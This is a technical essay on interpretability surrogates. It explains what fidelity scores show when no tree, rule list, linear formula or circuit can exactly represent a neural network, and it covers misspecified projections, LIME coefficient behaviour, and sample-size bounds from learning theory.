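# What high fidelity guarantees when an explanation cannot represent the model

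## Surrogates, fidelity scores and explanation classes that are too small

A neural network computes its output through a long series of calculations on learned numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can follow those calculations just by reading them. Researchers therefore often fit something simpler to the network, such as a short formula, a list of rules, a machine with a handful of states, or a small part of the network itself, and offer it as an explanation. The explanation's fidelity is its measured agreement with the network. High fidelity is worth having, but it is less clear what anyone can conclude from it, especially when no explanation of the chosen kind can reproduce the network exactly.

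The practice took its present form in the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* treated explanation as a second learning problem. Their algorithm, TREPAN, feeds inputs to a trained network, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests on the input) to reproduce those classes. It first expands the nodes that many inputs reach and where the tree and network still disagree. On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes, trees with at most 15 internal nodes matched their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. Craven and Shavlik judged these trees close approximations, but also remarked that in some domains only a very large tree would describe a network with high fidelity.

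### The objects involved

The model, f, is the network that needs explaining. The surrogate, g, is the simpler object fitted to it, and the explanation class, G, is the set of surrogates that a method may return. These letters come from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions. Any limit on size is part of the definition of G. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) gives "decision trees of depth 3" as an example of an interpretable class, which is much smaller than the set of all decision trees. The tested distribution, D, is the source of the inputs on which researchers compare f and g, such as the patients one hospital admitted last year.

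Surrogates come in many forms, and four of them recur in the literature.

- A linear formula adds up weighted features. For a model that predicts flu, it might give sneezing +0.5, headache +0.3 and absence of fatigue −0.2, and predict flu when the total is high enough.
- A rule list applies the first rule that fits: if fever and cough, output "flu"; otherwise, if sneezing, output "cold"; otherwise output "healthy".
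- A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s: each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it alone.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's own components and connections, proposed as what produces some behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, isolated one with 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a quoted string in Python code. One neuron is active at any quotation mark, another separates single marks from double ones, and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) copies the type of mark to the place where the string has to end.

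Unlike the other explanations, a circuit is a piece of the model and cannot run alone. To score it, researchers replace everything outside it with substitute values and compare the result with the intact model. Fidelity measured this way is called circuit faithfulness. Gao and colleagues froze the outside nodes at their average values. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, instead overwrote the outside connections with values from a second run on an altered input, such as a sentence with a name swapped.

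### Three formulas for fidelity

For a classifier, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two outputs coincide:

fidelity(g) = 1 − P[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

For a model with a numerical output, the usual measure is R squared, the share of the variance in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

The difference f − g inside the brackets is the residual, the part of the model's output that the surrogate leaves out. A score of 1 means a perfect match. A surrogate that always outputs the model's average output gets a score of 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

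Language models output a probability for every possible next token, and here the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over D:

KL = E[ Σ f(y|x) · log( f(y|x) / g(y|x) ) ], where the sum runs over the possible outputs y.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It also detects differences that the classifier formula misses. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the surrogate gives it 0.6, both answer "yes", so counting matching answers shows full agreement, but the divergence is about 0.23 (in natural logarithms). *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines circuit faithfulness as the average of a measure like this over a task's inputs, with the divergence as one option among several, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit. Other authors use scales on which a higher number means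 more faithful, so a faithfulness of 0.1 could be very good or very bad if the convention isn't stated.

All of these formulas compare g with f rather than with the truth, and the two comparisons can differ considerably. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The linear formula reached an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. On the actual costs, the network reached 0.87, and an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the data reached 0.78.

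### Why a score needs a baseline

Suppose a model outputs "no" on 95% of inputs. A surrogate that always outputs "no" then has 95% fidelity but contains no information about when the model outputs "yes". A surrogate with 96% fidelity on the same inputs closes only one fifth of the gap between that trivial rule and a perfect match, since (0.96 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2.

Besides constant output, another baseline worth computing is the agreement that accuracy alone guarantees. Two accurate classifiers must agree often, even if neither was fitted to the other. In Craven and Shavlik's voting task, the network was right on 92.2% of test examples, and a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data was right on 89.2%. Both must therefore have been right, and so agreed, on at least 81.4% of examples (92.2 + 89.2 − 100). TREPAN's fidelity of 95.9% on that task is well above this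 floor, but it should be compared with the floor rather than with zero.

R squared already measures improvement over a constant baseline. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no built-in baseline, so Khadka rescales it as 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection. The empty circuit then scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) similarly reports the share of the full model's task performance that a circuit recovers, relative to a model with all its attention heads removed. It also compares each circuit with random circuits of equal size to check whether the choice of components matters, not just their number.

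Even a score with a baseline can mislead when the inputs fall into a few obvious groups. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, studied a related case, using one language model as a stand-in for another, closed one. They compared how strongly Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o favoured one answer over the other on a set of true-or-false reading questions. The squared correlation was .66 over all questions but fell to .42 and .35 when the questions were split by correct answer. Much of the overall correlation came from both models making the easy distinction between true and false.

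### Where disagreement comes from

A surrogate with 88% fidelity disagrees with the model on 12% of inputs, and that 12% can have quite different causes. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of any learned predictor into three parts, and the split carries over directly. Write L(g) for the disagreement between g and f over D. Let g₀ be the best surrogate in the class, g₁ the one that fits the available sample best, and g₂ the one that the search procedure actually returns. Then

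L(g₂) = L(g₀) + [L(g₁) − L(g₀)] + [L(g₂) − L(g₁)].

L(g₀) is the class error, the disagreement that would remain with unlimited data and a perfect search. Statisticians call g₀ the projection of f onto G. The middle term is the error due to finite data, and the last is the error due to imperfect search. Suppose the best 15-node tree disagrees with the model on 8% of inputs, the tree that best fits the sample on 9%, and the tree that the algorithm finds on 12%. Then 8 of the 12 points are class error, 1 is due to finite data and 3 are due to imperfect search, so more data can remove only 1 point.

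The model can label any input, so finite data should be a minor problem as long as more inputs can be drawn from D. TREPAN generated extra inputs by drawing values at random for each feature, which gives an unlimited supply, but not necessarily from D. Search is often a larger problem. Finding the best formula with a fixed number of features is intractable for LIME, so Ribeiro and colleagues select the features by an approximate method and then fit the weights. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that the usual methods for growing trees and producing local explanations are also heuristics, and that researchers can compare their results with known optima or bounds, at least on smaller problems.

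If a surrogate has 95% fidelity over D, the class error is at most 5%, because the best surrogate in the class does at least as well. Low fidelity is much weaker evidence about the class, because the search may have missed a better surrogate.

Craven (1996) concluded in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that, because we usually don't know in advance whether a small tree can express what a given network computes, we should look for the member of the class that describes the network best. The agnostic guarantee in learning theory matches this aim. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method returns a surrogate g with L(g) ≤ L(g₀) + ε, where g₀ is the best surrogate in the class. The guarantee doesn't assume that any surrogate is correct, so it sets no upper bound on L(g₀). A method can therefore satisfy it even if its explanation disagrees with the model on a third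 of all inputs.

### Three ways to lie outside the class

A case is realizable when some surrogate in G matches the model exactly, and misspecified when none does. Misspecification can occur because the surrogates have the wrong form or because the size limit is too tight. There is also another kind of mismatch that neither term covers.

No linear formula with a cut-off, whatever its size, can match a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. The formula's total would have to rise when either switch is on alone but fall back when both are on. If all four settings are equally common, the best such formula still gets one of them wrong, a class error of 25%. If both switches are on in only 2% of cases, the formula "at least one switch is on" has 98% fidelity, but it is wrong about how the switches interact. Ribeiro and colleagues give the practical example of a model that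 labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by listing patches whose presence matters, and no list of patches can express a tint that covers the whole picture.

In other cases the surrogate has the right form but is too small to match the model. With ten switches, and a model that outputs 1 when an odd number are on, a tree that tests one switch at a time can match the model exactly, but it needs 1,023 internal nodes. A tree limited to 15 does barely better than chance when all settings are equally common. Size matters for circuits too, and Gao and colleagues could make theirs as accurate as they wished by including more edges. Researchers can also narrow the range of inputs instead of enlarging the surrogate. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted simple linear classifiers to a network on regions of different sizes around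 one input. Fidelity improved as the region shrank from its widest setting, but the weight on one feature changed from positive to negative, so the narrower surrogate gave a different account of what that feature does.

Finally, G may contain the model's function but not its mechanism, the internal steps by which the model computes its output. A tree with three tests reproduces the two-switch model on every possible input, so the case is realizable and the class error is zero. But the network may add the two inputs and compare the sum with two thresholds, and a tree of yes-or-no tests contains no sums. Comparing more outputs could not reveal this difference, because the tree and the network agree on every input.

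### What readers conclude from a high score

The most modest conclusion from a high fidelity score is that the surrogate and the model will agree on further inputs like those tested. Supporting it requires measuring fidelity on enough fresh inputs from D. Craven explained that using inputs not used to fit the surrogate keeps the estimate unbiased, and that drawing them from the real distribution counts each kind of case as often as it occurs.

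Readers often expect the surrogate to agree with the model on other inputs too. Justifying that expectation takes tests on those inputs, or some argument about how f and g behave there. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a network and its linear surrogate were trained to predict California house prices using districts in the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity on those districts was about 0.65. It stayed about the same in the richest tenth but fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth. Readers could not have told from the original score whether fidelity would rise or fall at either end. In the two-switch example, agreement drops even further, from 98% to 0% on inputs where both switches are on.

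Matching outputs are weak evidence that a surrogate works the way the model does, even when the surrogate is part of the model. A circuit may agree with the full model on a sample and still compute "a vastly different function", according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a harder case, in which two circuits with little overlap are both faithful across the same task distribution. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that meets the stated criteria, so faithfulness alone does not identify the circuit in this case.

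Testing claims about mechanism requires interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input or an internal value that show what depends on it. Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from the reading questions one at a time and recorded how much each deletion shifted a model's answer. Across all pairs of their eleven models, the median squared correlation between models was .718 for the answers and .451 for the effects of the deletions. Even a high correlation for the deletions would have been evidence only about what the models respond to in a text, because testing claims about the steps inside a network requires interventions inside it. Gao and colleagues used such interventions to trace how a small model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and found that it averages a signal for open brackets over the whole preceding text. A rule such as "close with two brackets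 inside a nested list" would match the model on short lists. But the averaging implies that the signal weakens as a list grows, and the model did fail to close nested brackets correctly on longer lists.

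## What fitting returns when no surrogate in the class is correct

A fitting procedure returns a surrogate even when no member of the explanation class matches the model. Statisticians have studied the corresponding problem for decades, because real data rarely follow the formulas people fit to them, and their results apply here almost unchanged. In statistics, however, "the model" usually means the class of candidate formulas, and "the truth" means whatever generated the data. When researchers explain a network, the class is G, and the network takes the place of the truth.

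### Where a misspecified fit converges

Maximum likelihood picks the member of a class that gives the observed outputs the highest probability. Peter Huber analysed it in 1967 without assuming that any member was correct. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that even when no member is correct, the estimate converges to a well-defined limit as data accumulate. This limit, called the pseudo-true parameter, is the parameter of the projection, the best surrogate in the class. Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes this as giving up convergence to the truth and asking only for "convergence to the best approximation to the truth".

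Lecture notes from Stanford derive the limit in two lines. Write g_θ for the surrogate with parameters θ, draw x from D, and draw y from the model's output distribution at x. Then

E[log g_θ(y|x)] = E[log f(y|x)] − KL(θ),

where KL(θ) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the surrogate. With enough data, maximum likelihood maximises the left side. The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ, so the same θ minimises the divergence.

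For numerical outputs, least squares leads to the surrogate that minimises E[(f(x) − g(x))²]. This is a special case of the same result, because if the surrogate treats the output as normally distributed around g(x) with fixed variance, the log-probability is a constant minus a multiple of the squared difference.

*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) lists the conditions the theory needs in the regular case. One is that a single parameter value is best. Trees and rule lists often violate this condition because several of them can be about equally close to the model.

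When the class consists of linear formulas with an intercept, the residual r = f − g₀ has a useful property:

E[r(x)] = 0 and E[r(x)·x_j] = 0 for every feature x_j.

If the residual rose with some feature, a slightly larger weight on that feature would reduce the error, so g₀ would not be the best formula. The variance of the model's output is therefore the variance of g₀ plus E[r²], which is why R squared can be read as the share of the variance that g₀ explains. Fitting produces these zero correlations however bad the fit is, so they are not evidence that the surrogate has captured everything about a feature. If a size limit forces the formula to drop some features, the residual can correlate with them.

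### A line fitted to x squared

Suppose a model computes f(x) = x² and G is the set of all straight lines. No line equals x² on an interval, so G is misspecified. If x is uniform on [0, 1], the best line can be computed from E[x] = 1/2, E[x²] = 1/3, E[x³] = 1/4 and E[x⁴] = 1/5.

- The covariance of x and x² is 1/4 − (1/2)(1/3) = 1/12, and the variance of x is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The slope is their ratio, 1.
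- The line passes through the point of averages, so its intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The best line is x − 1/6.
- The variance of x² is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, of which the line reproduces 1/12. R squared is therefore (1/12) / (4/45) = 15/16, or about 0.94.
- The mean squared error is 4/45 − 1/12 = 1/180, so the typical disagreement is about 0.075.

The residual is x² − x + 1/6, which is 1/6 at both ends of the interval and −1/12 in the middle. It averages to zero and is uncorrelated with x, but x determines it completely. It contains all of the curvature that distinguishes this model from a line.

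Keeping the model fixed and changing only the distribution of inputs gives quite different lines.

| Inputs uniform on | Best line | R squared | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | x − 1/6 | 0.94 | 1/180 |
| [−1, 0] | −x − 1/6 | 0.94 | 1/180 |
| [−1, 1] | 1/3 | 0 | 16/180 |
| [−1/2, 1/2] | 1/12 | 0 | 1/180 |
| [1, 2] | 3x − 13/6 | 0.99 | 1/180 |

For the model f(x) = x², the best line on any interval [a, b] has slope a + b and mean squared error (b − a)⁴/180. Someone who tests the model on [0, 1] would report that the output rises with x, someone who tests it on [−1, 0] would report that it falls, and both would have a fidelity (R squared) of 0.94. On [−1, 1] the best line is flat, although the output depends only on x. R squared is also a poor guide to the class error here. Every interval of length 1 has the same mean squared error, but R squared ranges from 0 to 0.99 because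 it compares the error with how much the output varies. The line that fits well on [0, 1] is also far off at x = 3, where it gives 2.83 and the model gives 9.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove the general version for linear regression. The best slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. Two studies can therefore fit the same kind of formula to the same variables, get different coefficients, and both be right about their own populations. Researchers can also use this result to test whether a model is linear. If reweighting the inputs changes a linear surrogate's coefficients by more than sampling error can explain, the model is not linear.

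The best surrogate also depends on the loss. For f(x) = x³ on [−1, 1], the best line through the origin has slope 0.6 under squared error, 0.5 under absolute error and 0.75 under worst-case error. A coefficient therefore reflects the model, the distribution and the loss together. In the realizable case, one surrogate has zero error under every distribution and loss, so neither affects the coefficient as long as the inputs vary enough to determine the line.

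### What a narrow confidence interval surrounds

Researchers estimate the best line from a finite sample, and the estimate varies from sample to sample. In textbook regression, this variation comes from noise in the outputs. A network that always gives the same output for the same input has no such noise, but its linear surrogate still varies. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with two samples of five points from the same noiseless curve, which give different lines. If the points came from a noiseless straight line instead, both samples would give back that line.

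For a line in one variable with mean μ, fitted to N random inputs, the variance of the estimated slope is approximately

(1/N) · E[(x − μ)² r(x)²] / Var(x)².

This is the sandwich variance. The name comes from the version for many features, in which a matrix built from the residuals sits between two copies of another matrix. The textbook formula, (1/N) · E[r(x)²] / Var(x), treats the residual as noise of the same size everywhere. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) shows that the sandwich variance reduces to the textbook formula if the true relationship is linear and the noise has constant variance.

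For x² on [0, 1], the sandwich variance of the slope is 11/(105N) and the textbook variance is 7/(105N). The textbook standard error is about 20% too small because the residual is largest near 0 and 1, where inputs have the most leverage on the slope. A nominal 95% confidence interval based on that standard error would contain the best slope about 88% of the time.

Under misspecification, the textbook standard error can be too small or too large. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on features of each tract. For the percentage of vacant property, the textbook standard error was 0.90 and the sandwich standard error was 1.36, while for median income they were 0.19 and 0.11. Bayesian credible intervals can also have the wrong width because, as Bochkina explains, the spread of the posterior distribution generally doesn't match the sandwich variance when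 the model is misspecified.

Even a correct interval measures uncertainty about the projection, not the projection's distance from the model. With a million inputs, the sandwich interval for the slope in the example is 1 ± 0.0006, but the line still has a mean squared error of 1/180. A thousand times more data would make the interval about 30 times narrower without reducing that error. A reader who sees a coefficient of 1.000 with a tiny margin may take it as a precise fact about how the model responds to x, but the model's rate of change on [0, 1] ranges from 0 to 2.

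The sandwich formula contains the residual, so for a deterministic network, a standard error above zero shows that no line matches the network exactly. But the standard error depends on both the size of the residual and the number of inputs, so measuring the class error requires looking directly at the disagreement between the line and the network.

### Linear explanations of single predictions

LIME fits a linear formula around one input, and people often read its coefficients as the importance of each feature to the model's prediction for that input. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) works out what the coefficients converge to in the default version for tables of numbers. That version has four steps.

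1. It cuts the range of each feature into p bins (four by default) that hold equal shares of the training data.
2. It generates artificial examples by choosing a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value inside it.
3. It records, for each feature, a 1 if the artificial example falls in the same bin as the input to be explained and a 0 otherwise.
4. It fits a linear formula in these 0s and 1s to the model's outputs. Each example has weight exp(−m/2ν²), where m is the number of features in a different bin and ν, the bandwidth, sets the width of the neighbourhood.

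The distribution D in this procedure is artificial. Step 2 draws the features independently, so any correlation between them in the real data disappears.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any bounded model, the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of artificial examples grows, and they give those values explicitly. The formula is simplest for a very wide neighbourhood, where the coefficient of feature j is

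β_j = p/(p − 1) · (E[f | feature j in its bin] − E[f]).

The coefficient for a bin equals the model's average output when the feature is inside the bin minus its average output when the feature is outside. Suppose the model is x² on [0, 1], the input is x = 0.3, and values are spread evenly within each quarter of the interval. The average output is 0.146 inside the bin from 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.396 outside it, so the coefficient is −0.25. The negative coefficient is correct as a comparison between this bin and the others, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the output falls as x increases, because it rises everywhere on the interval.

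Binning also makes LIME only approximate for linear models, because a formula in 0s and 1s cannot reproduce a steady slope. An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), studied a variant that weights examples by their actual distance from the input. For linear models, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope in that feature, so features the model ignores get zero. But the factor differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients at one input were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero.

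Reading the coefficient as the average value inside the bin minus the average outside explains the zero. As the neighbourhood widens, the centre of the weighted examples moves from the input towards the average of the training data. If the centre reaches the exact middle of the bin, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. The coefficient has opposite signs just before and just after that point, even though the model has not changed.

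This sensitivity can also arise without bins. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) turned binning off and used LIME to explain a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on data about wine. At a bandwidth of 0.1 all coefficients were zero, and going from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines whose scores the paper plots, R squared never exceeded about 60%. The paper traced the zeros to the order of LIME's steps. LIME draws its examples first and weights them later, so in a narrow neighbourhood almost all the weight falls on the input itself, and a constant fits that one point perfectly. The paper's alternative draws the examples from a region that shrinks with the bandwidth. If the model is smooth, the coefficients then approach its gradient (its rates of change at the input). But a random forest is constant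 over small regions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a very narrow neighbourhood is useless with this method too.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) likewise finds that slight changes in bandwidth can alter LIME's coefficients considerably on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. It explains that nobody can simply pick the right bandwidth because the true local importance is unknown in real applications. Misspecification adds to the difficulty because there may be no single true value. For example, near x = 0, the best linear fit to f(x) = x³ − x depends on the interval. On [−0.5, 0.5] it has slope −0.85 and an R squared of 0.99, and on [−3, 3] it has slope 4.4 and an R squared of 0.78. Each slope is correct for its interval. Poyiadzi and colleagues observed the same kind of reversal when they shrank the region around an input.

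An explanation fitted to the neighbourhood with the best score can still fit other neighbourhoods badly. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem to this effect. Let d be the smallest worst-case disagreement that any surrogate in the class can achieve over all inputs. If an explanation fits one neighbourhood of an input well, its worst disagreement in some other neighbourhood of that input is at least d. For lines and x² on [0, 3], d is 1.125, measured as absolute error. The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and it may be one that nobody cares about.

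A local surrogate can also be wrong at the input it is supposed to explain, because least squares minimises average error and doesn't require an exact match at any particular point. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require the surrogate to reproduce the model's output at that input. In their experiments, LIME systematically failed to reproduce this output but sometimes had lower average error over the neighbourhood, which they attribute to its not having to meet this requirement. The requirement makes the class of surrogates smaller, so the best surrogate in the smaller class can't have lower average error than the best in the full class.

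Garreau and von Luxburg encourage users to generate as many artificial examples as possible, so that repeated runs give the same explanation. This is sound advice for reducing sampling error, but agreement between runs shows only that the coefficients are close to the projection, which may still match the model poorly.

### Eshbaugh's linearity score

If the best surrogate in a class still misses part of the model, the effect of that part matters. Eshbaugh studied this for linear surrogates of whole networks. The linearity score λ(f) is the R squared between a network and its best linear surrogate, so 1 − λ(f) is the class error as a share of the network's output variance. The baseline for each dataset was an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the data.

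As a check, a network was trained on a synthetic dataset whose target was x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network reached an R squared of 0.98 on the target, and its linearity score was −0.01. Since x·sin(x) has the same value at x and −x, the line that fits it best is flat, just as for x² on [−1, 1].

For medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, but the surrogate predicted the actual costs worse than even the baseline did. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's predictive gains come from parts of its function that the surrogate doesn't capture.

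The theory of projections supports this conclusion but explains only part of the surrogate's shortfall. No line can fit the data better than the best line, which the baseline estimates. So any linear surrogate, whatever its fidelity, must fall short of the network by at least the gap between the network's R squared of 0.87 on the costs and the baseline's 0.78. A small residual can contain nearly all of this gap. If the network's predictions were the true average cost for each kind of patient, the 8% of their variance that the surrogate misses would be worth about 0.07 of R squared on the costs.

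The surrogate's further drop, from 0.78 to 0.67, must have another cause. If the network predicted the true averages, its best line would be identical to the best line for the data. The drop must therefore come from network errors that a line could correct, or from finite data and imperfect fitting. Network errors are unlikely to explain all of it. If both lines were exact projections on the same data, adding a linear correction to the network would raise its score from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for data of this kind. The conclusion that the surrogate loses the network's advantage is thus well founded, but its defeat by the baseline may be partly due to the particular experiment. The evidence also comes from a single case, because only one of Eshbaugh's three datasets combined a nonlinear network with high fidelity.

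A surrogate with similar fidelity in two regions can be less accurate than the model in one and more accurate in the other. In the California housing data, the surrogate's fidelity was about equal in the middle of the income range and in the richest tenth of districts, but it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle and more accurately in the richest tenth.

### When a projection is a good summary

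A projection can be useful even though it describes the model incorrectly. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2025) treats it as the natural target when no member of a class is correct, and it often answers a sensible question about averages. Buja and colleagues suggest interpreting a regression slope through the slopes between pairs of data points. For x², the slope between points a and b is a + b. On [0, 1] these pairwise slopes range from 0 to 2, and their average, with more weight on pairs that are further apart, is 1. The slope of the best line therefore correctly describes how the output changes with x, on average, across that range.

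Projections also behave predictably in some respects. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's limiting coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of the coefficients for each. They also show that if a model's outputs change only slightly on every input, the coefficients change only by a bounded amount. Both results assume a fixed distribution of examples, and a small change in that distribution can change the coefficients substantially.

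Suppose that 99% of inputs are still uniform on [0, 1] but 1% are at x = 10. The best line for x² now has a slope of 9.7 instead of 1. Its R squared is 0.93, almost the same as before, because the rare inputs account for most of the variance in the output. The line is useless on the other 99% of inputs, where its R squared is about −70, but the overall score doesn't show this.

The Kullback–Leibler projection has a similar weakness. In an example from Park and colleagues, the data come from a standard bell curve centred at 0, except for a tiny fraction ε near a distant value a. Among bell curves of the same width, the one with the smallest divergence is centred at about εa. If ε is 0.001 and a is 10,000, the centre is about 10. Yet about 90% of samples of 100 points would contain no outlier, and those samples would give no reason to put the centre near 10.

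Another of their examples shows that rare outputs cause the same trouble. Suppose a model outputs "yes" with a tiny probability, such as one in a million, and "no" otherwise, and the class has only two surrogates: one always outputs "no" and the other tosses a fair coin. The divergence is infinite for any surrogate that gives zero probability to an output the model can produce, so the coin is the projection. The coin matches the model's usual answer only half the time, while the rejected surrogate always matches it.

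Park and colleagues propose methods for more stable targets. One target is the projection under the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two probabilities and never exceeds 1, so rare outputs contribute little. This projection stays near 0 in the bell-curve example. In the yes-or-no example, it is the surrogate that always outputs "no", which doesn't help someone who needs to know when the model outputs "yes".

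## What a finite number of test inputs can establish

Misspecification changes what a surrogate's coefficients mean, but it doesn't make the surrogate's fidelity harder to measure. Once researchers have settled on a surrogate, they can estimate how often it disagrees with the model on D by comparing the two on a random sample from D. Choosing a good surrogate takes more inputs than testing one, and if no surrogate in the class is close to the model, more inputs won't help researchers find one that is.

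### Testing a surrogate that is already fixed

Suppose g and f disagree on a share p of the inputs in D. The probability that n independent test inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1%, the probability of finding no disagreement in 3,000 tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and a larger p would make it lower. So 3,000 tests without a disagreement show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. For other values of n, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

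If some tests do show disagreement, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed rate can stray from the true one. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the version in Krishnamurthy's *Lecture 3* (2017) is

P(|observed rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,450. That many tests are enough to estimate any fidelity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Because the inequality holds for every possible fidelity, it often gives a larger n than necessary. If the fidelity is near 95%, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,800.

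Neither calculation depends on the explanation class, the number of parameters in the network or the number of features in an input. But both require independent inputs from D, and Hoeffding's inequality also requires a measure with known upper and lower limits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit. For example, if the divergence is 1,000 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its average is 0.1. But about 74% of test sets of 3,000 inputs would contain only inputs with zero divergence, and so would give an estimate of zero.

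The same tests give a much weaker bound on the disagreement rate within a small group of inputs. If a group makes up 2% of D, then 3,000 tests include only about 60 of its members, and if the surrogate and the model agree on all 60, the disagreement rate within the group is bounded only below about 5%. Agreement on every test also cannot prove that a case is realizable, because a model that differs from the surrogate on one input in a million would almost certainly pass all 3,000.

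### When the same inputs chose the surrogate

These calculations fail if the test inputs were used to choose the surrogate. Suppose a class contains a million surrogates and each disagrees with the model on 10% of D. Each has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of matching the model on 100 random inputs, so about 27 of the million should do so. A search for the best score will return one of these, and it will match on all 100 inputs because the search covered so many candidates. For a surrogate chosen in advance, the same result would have indicated a disagreement rate below 3%.

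The simplest remedy is to test the chosen surrogate on fresh inputs from D, which the network can label. Comparing several finished surrogates on one test set causes a mild form of the same problem. Someone who compares 20 and reports the best needs about 33,400 inputs, instead of 18,450, to be confident that all 20 scores are within one point of their true values.

### Bounds for a whole class

Learning theory also gives guarantees for surrogates chosen on the sample itself. For a finite class, the argument extends the calculation for a single surrogate. A surrogate with a disagreement rate above ε matches the model on n random inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The probability that any such surrogate in the class does so is therefore at most |G|·exp(−εn), where |G| is the number of surrogates. This falls to δ when

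n = log(|G|/δ) / ε.

In the realizable case, at least one surrogate matches the model on every sample input, so a complete search will find one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the surrogate it finds has a disagreement rate of at most ε on D.

If no surrogate matches the whole sample, this argument gives no guarantee. Instead, one can use Hoeffding's inequality to require that every surrogate's observed rate be within ε/2 of its true rate. This is called a uniform bound because it holds for all surrogates at once, and it needs

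n = 2 log(2|G|/δ) / ε².

As before, g₀ is the best surrogate in the class and g₁ the one that fits the sample best. The true rate of g₁ is at most ε/2 above its observed rate, which is no higher than that of g₀, which in turn is at most ε/2 above the true rate of g₀. So L(g₁) ≤ L(g₀) + ε, which is the agnostic guarantee. For ε = δ = 0.05, the two formulas give these sample sizes:

| Surrogates in the class | Inputs needed if realizable | Inputs needed if not |
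|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 199 | about 8,500 |
| 1 million | 337 | about 14,000 |
| 1 trillion | 613 | about 25,100 |

The number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, so the size matters little. Precision matters much more in the misspecified case, where halving ε quadruples the number of inputs instead of doubling it.

The larger sample also supports a weaker conclusion. In the realizable case, 337 inputs lead to a surrogate that disagrees with the model on at most 5% of D. In the misspecified case, 14,000 inputs lead to one whose disagreement rate is at most 5 percentage points above that of the best surrogate in the class, however often that best surrogate disagrees with the model.

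In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) used "agnostic" in its root sense of "not known", because the designer of a learning method gives up the belief that the target has a simple explanation. They warned that if the target is too complex, even the best approximation may have significant error. Their framework builds on David Haussler's from 1992, which extended PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of learning from examples, to cases where there may be no correct hypothesis. They added a "touchstone class" of functions. The learned function has to do nearly as well as the best function in that class, but it may come from a larger class. Applied to explanations, this would allow a method to return a tree with 50 nodes and guarantee only that it does nearly as well as the best tree with 15.

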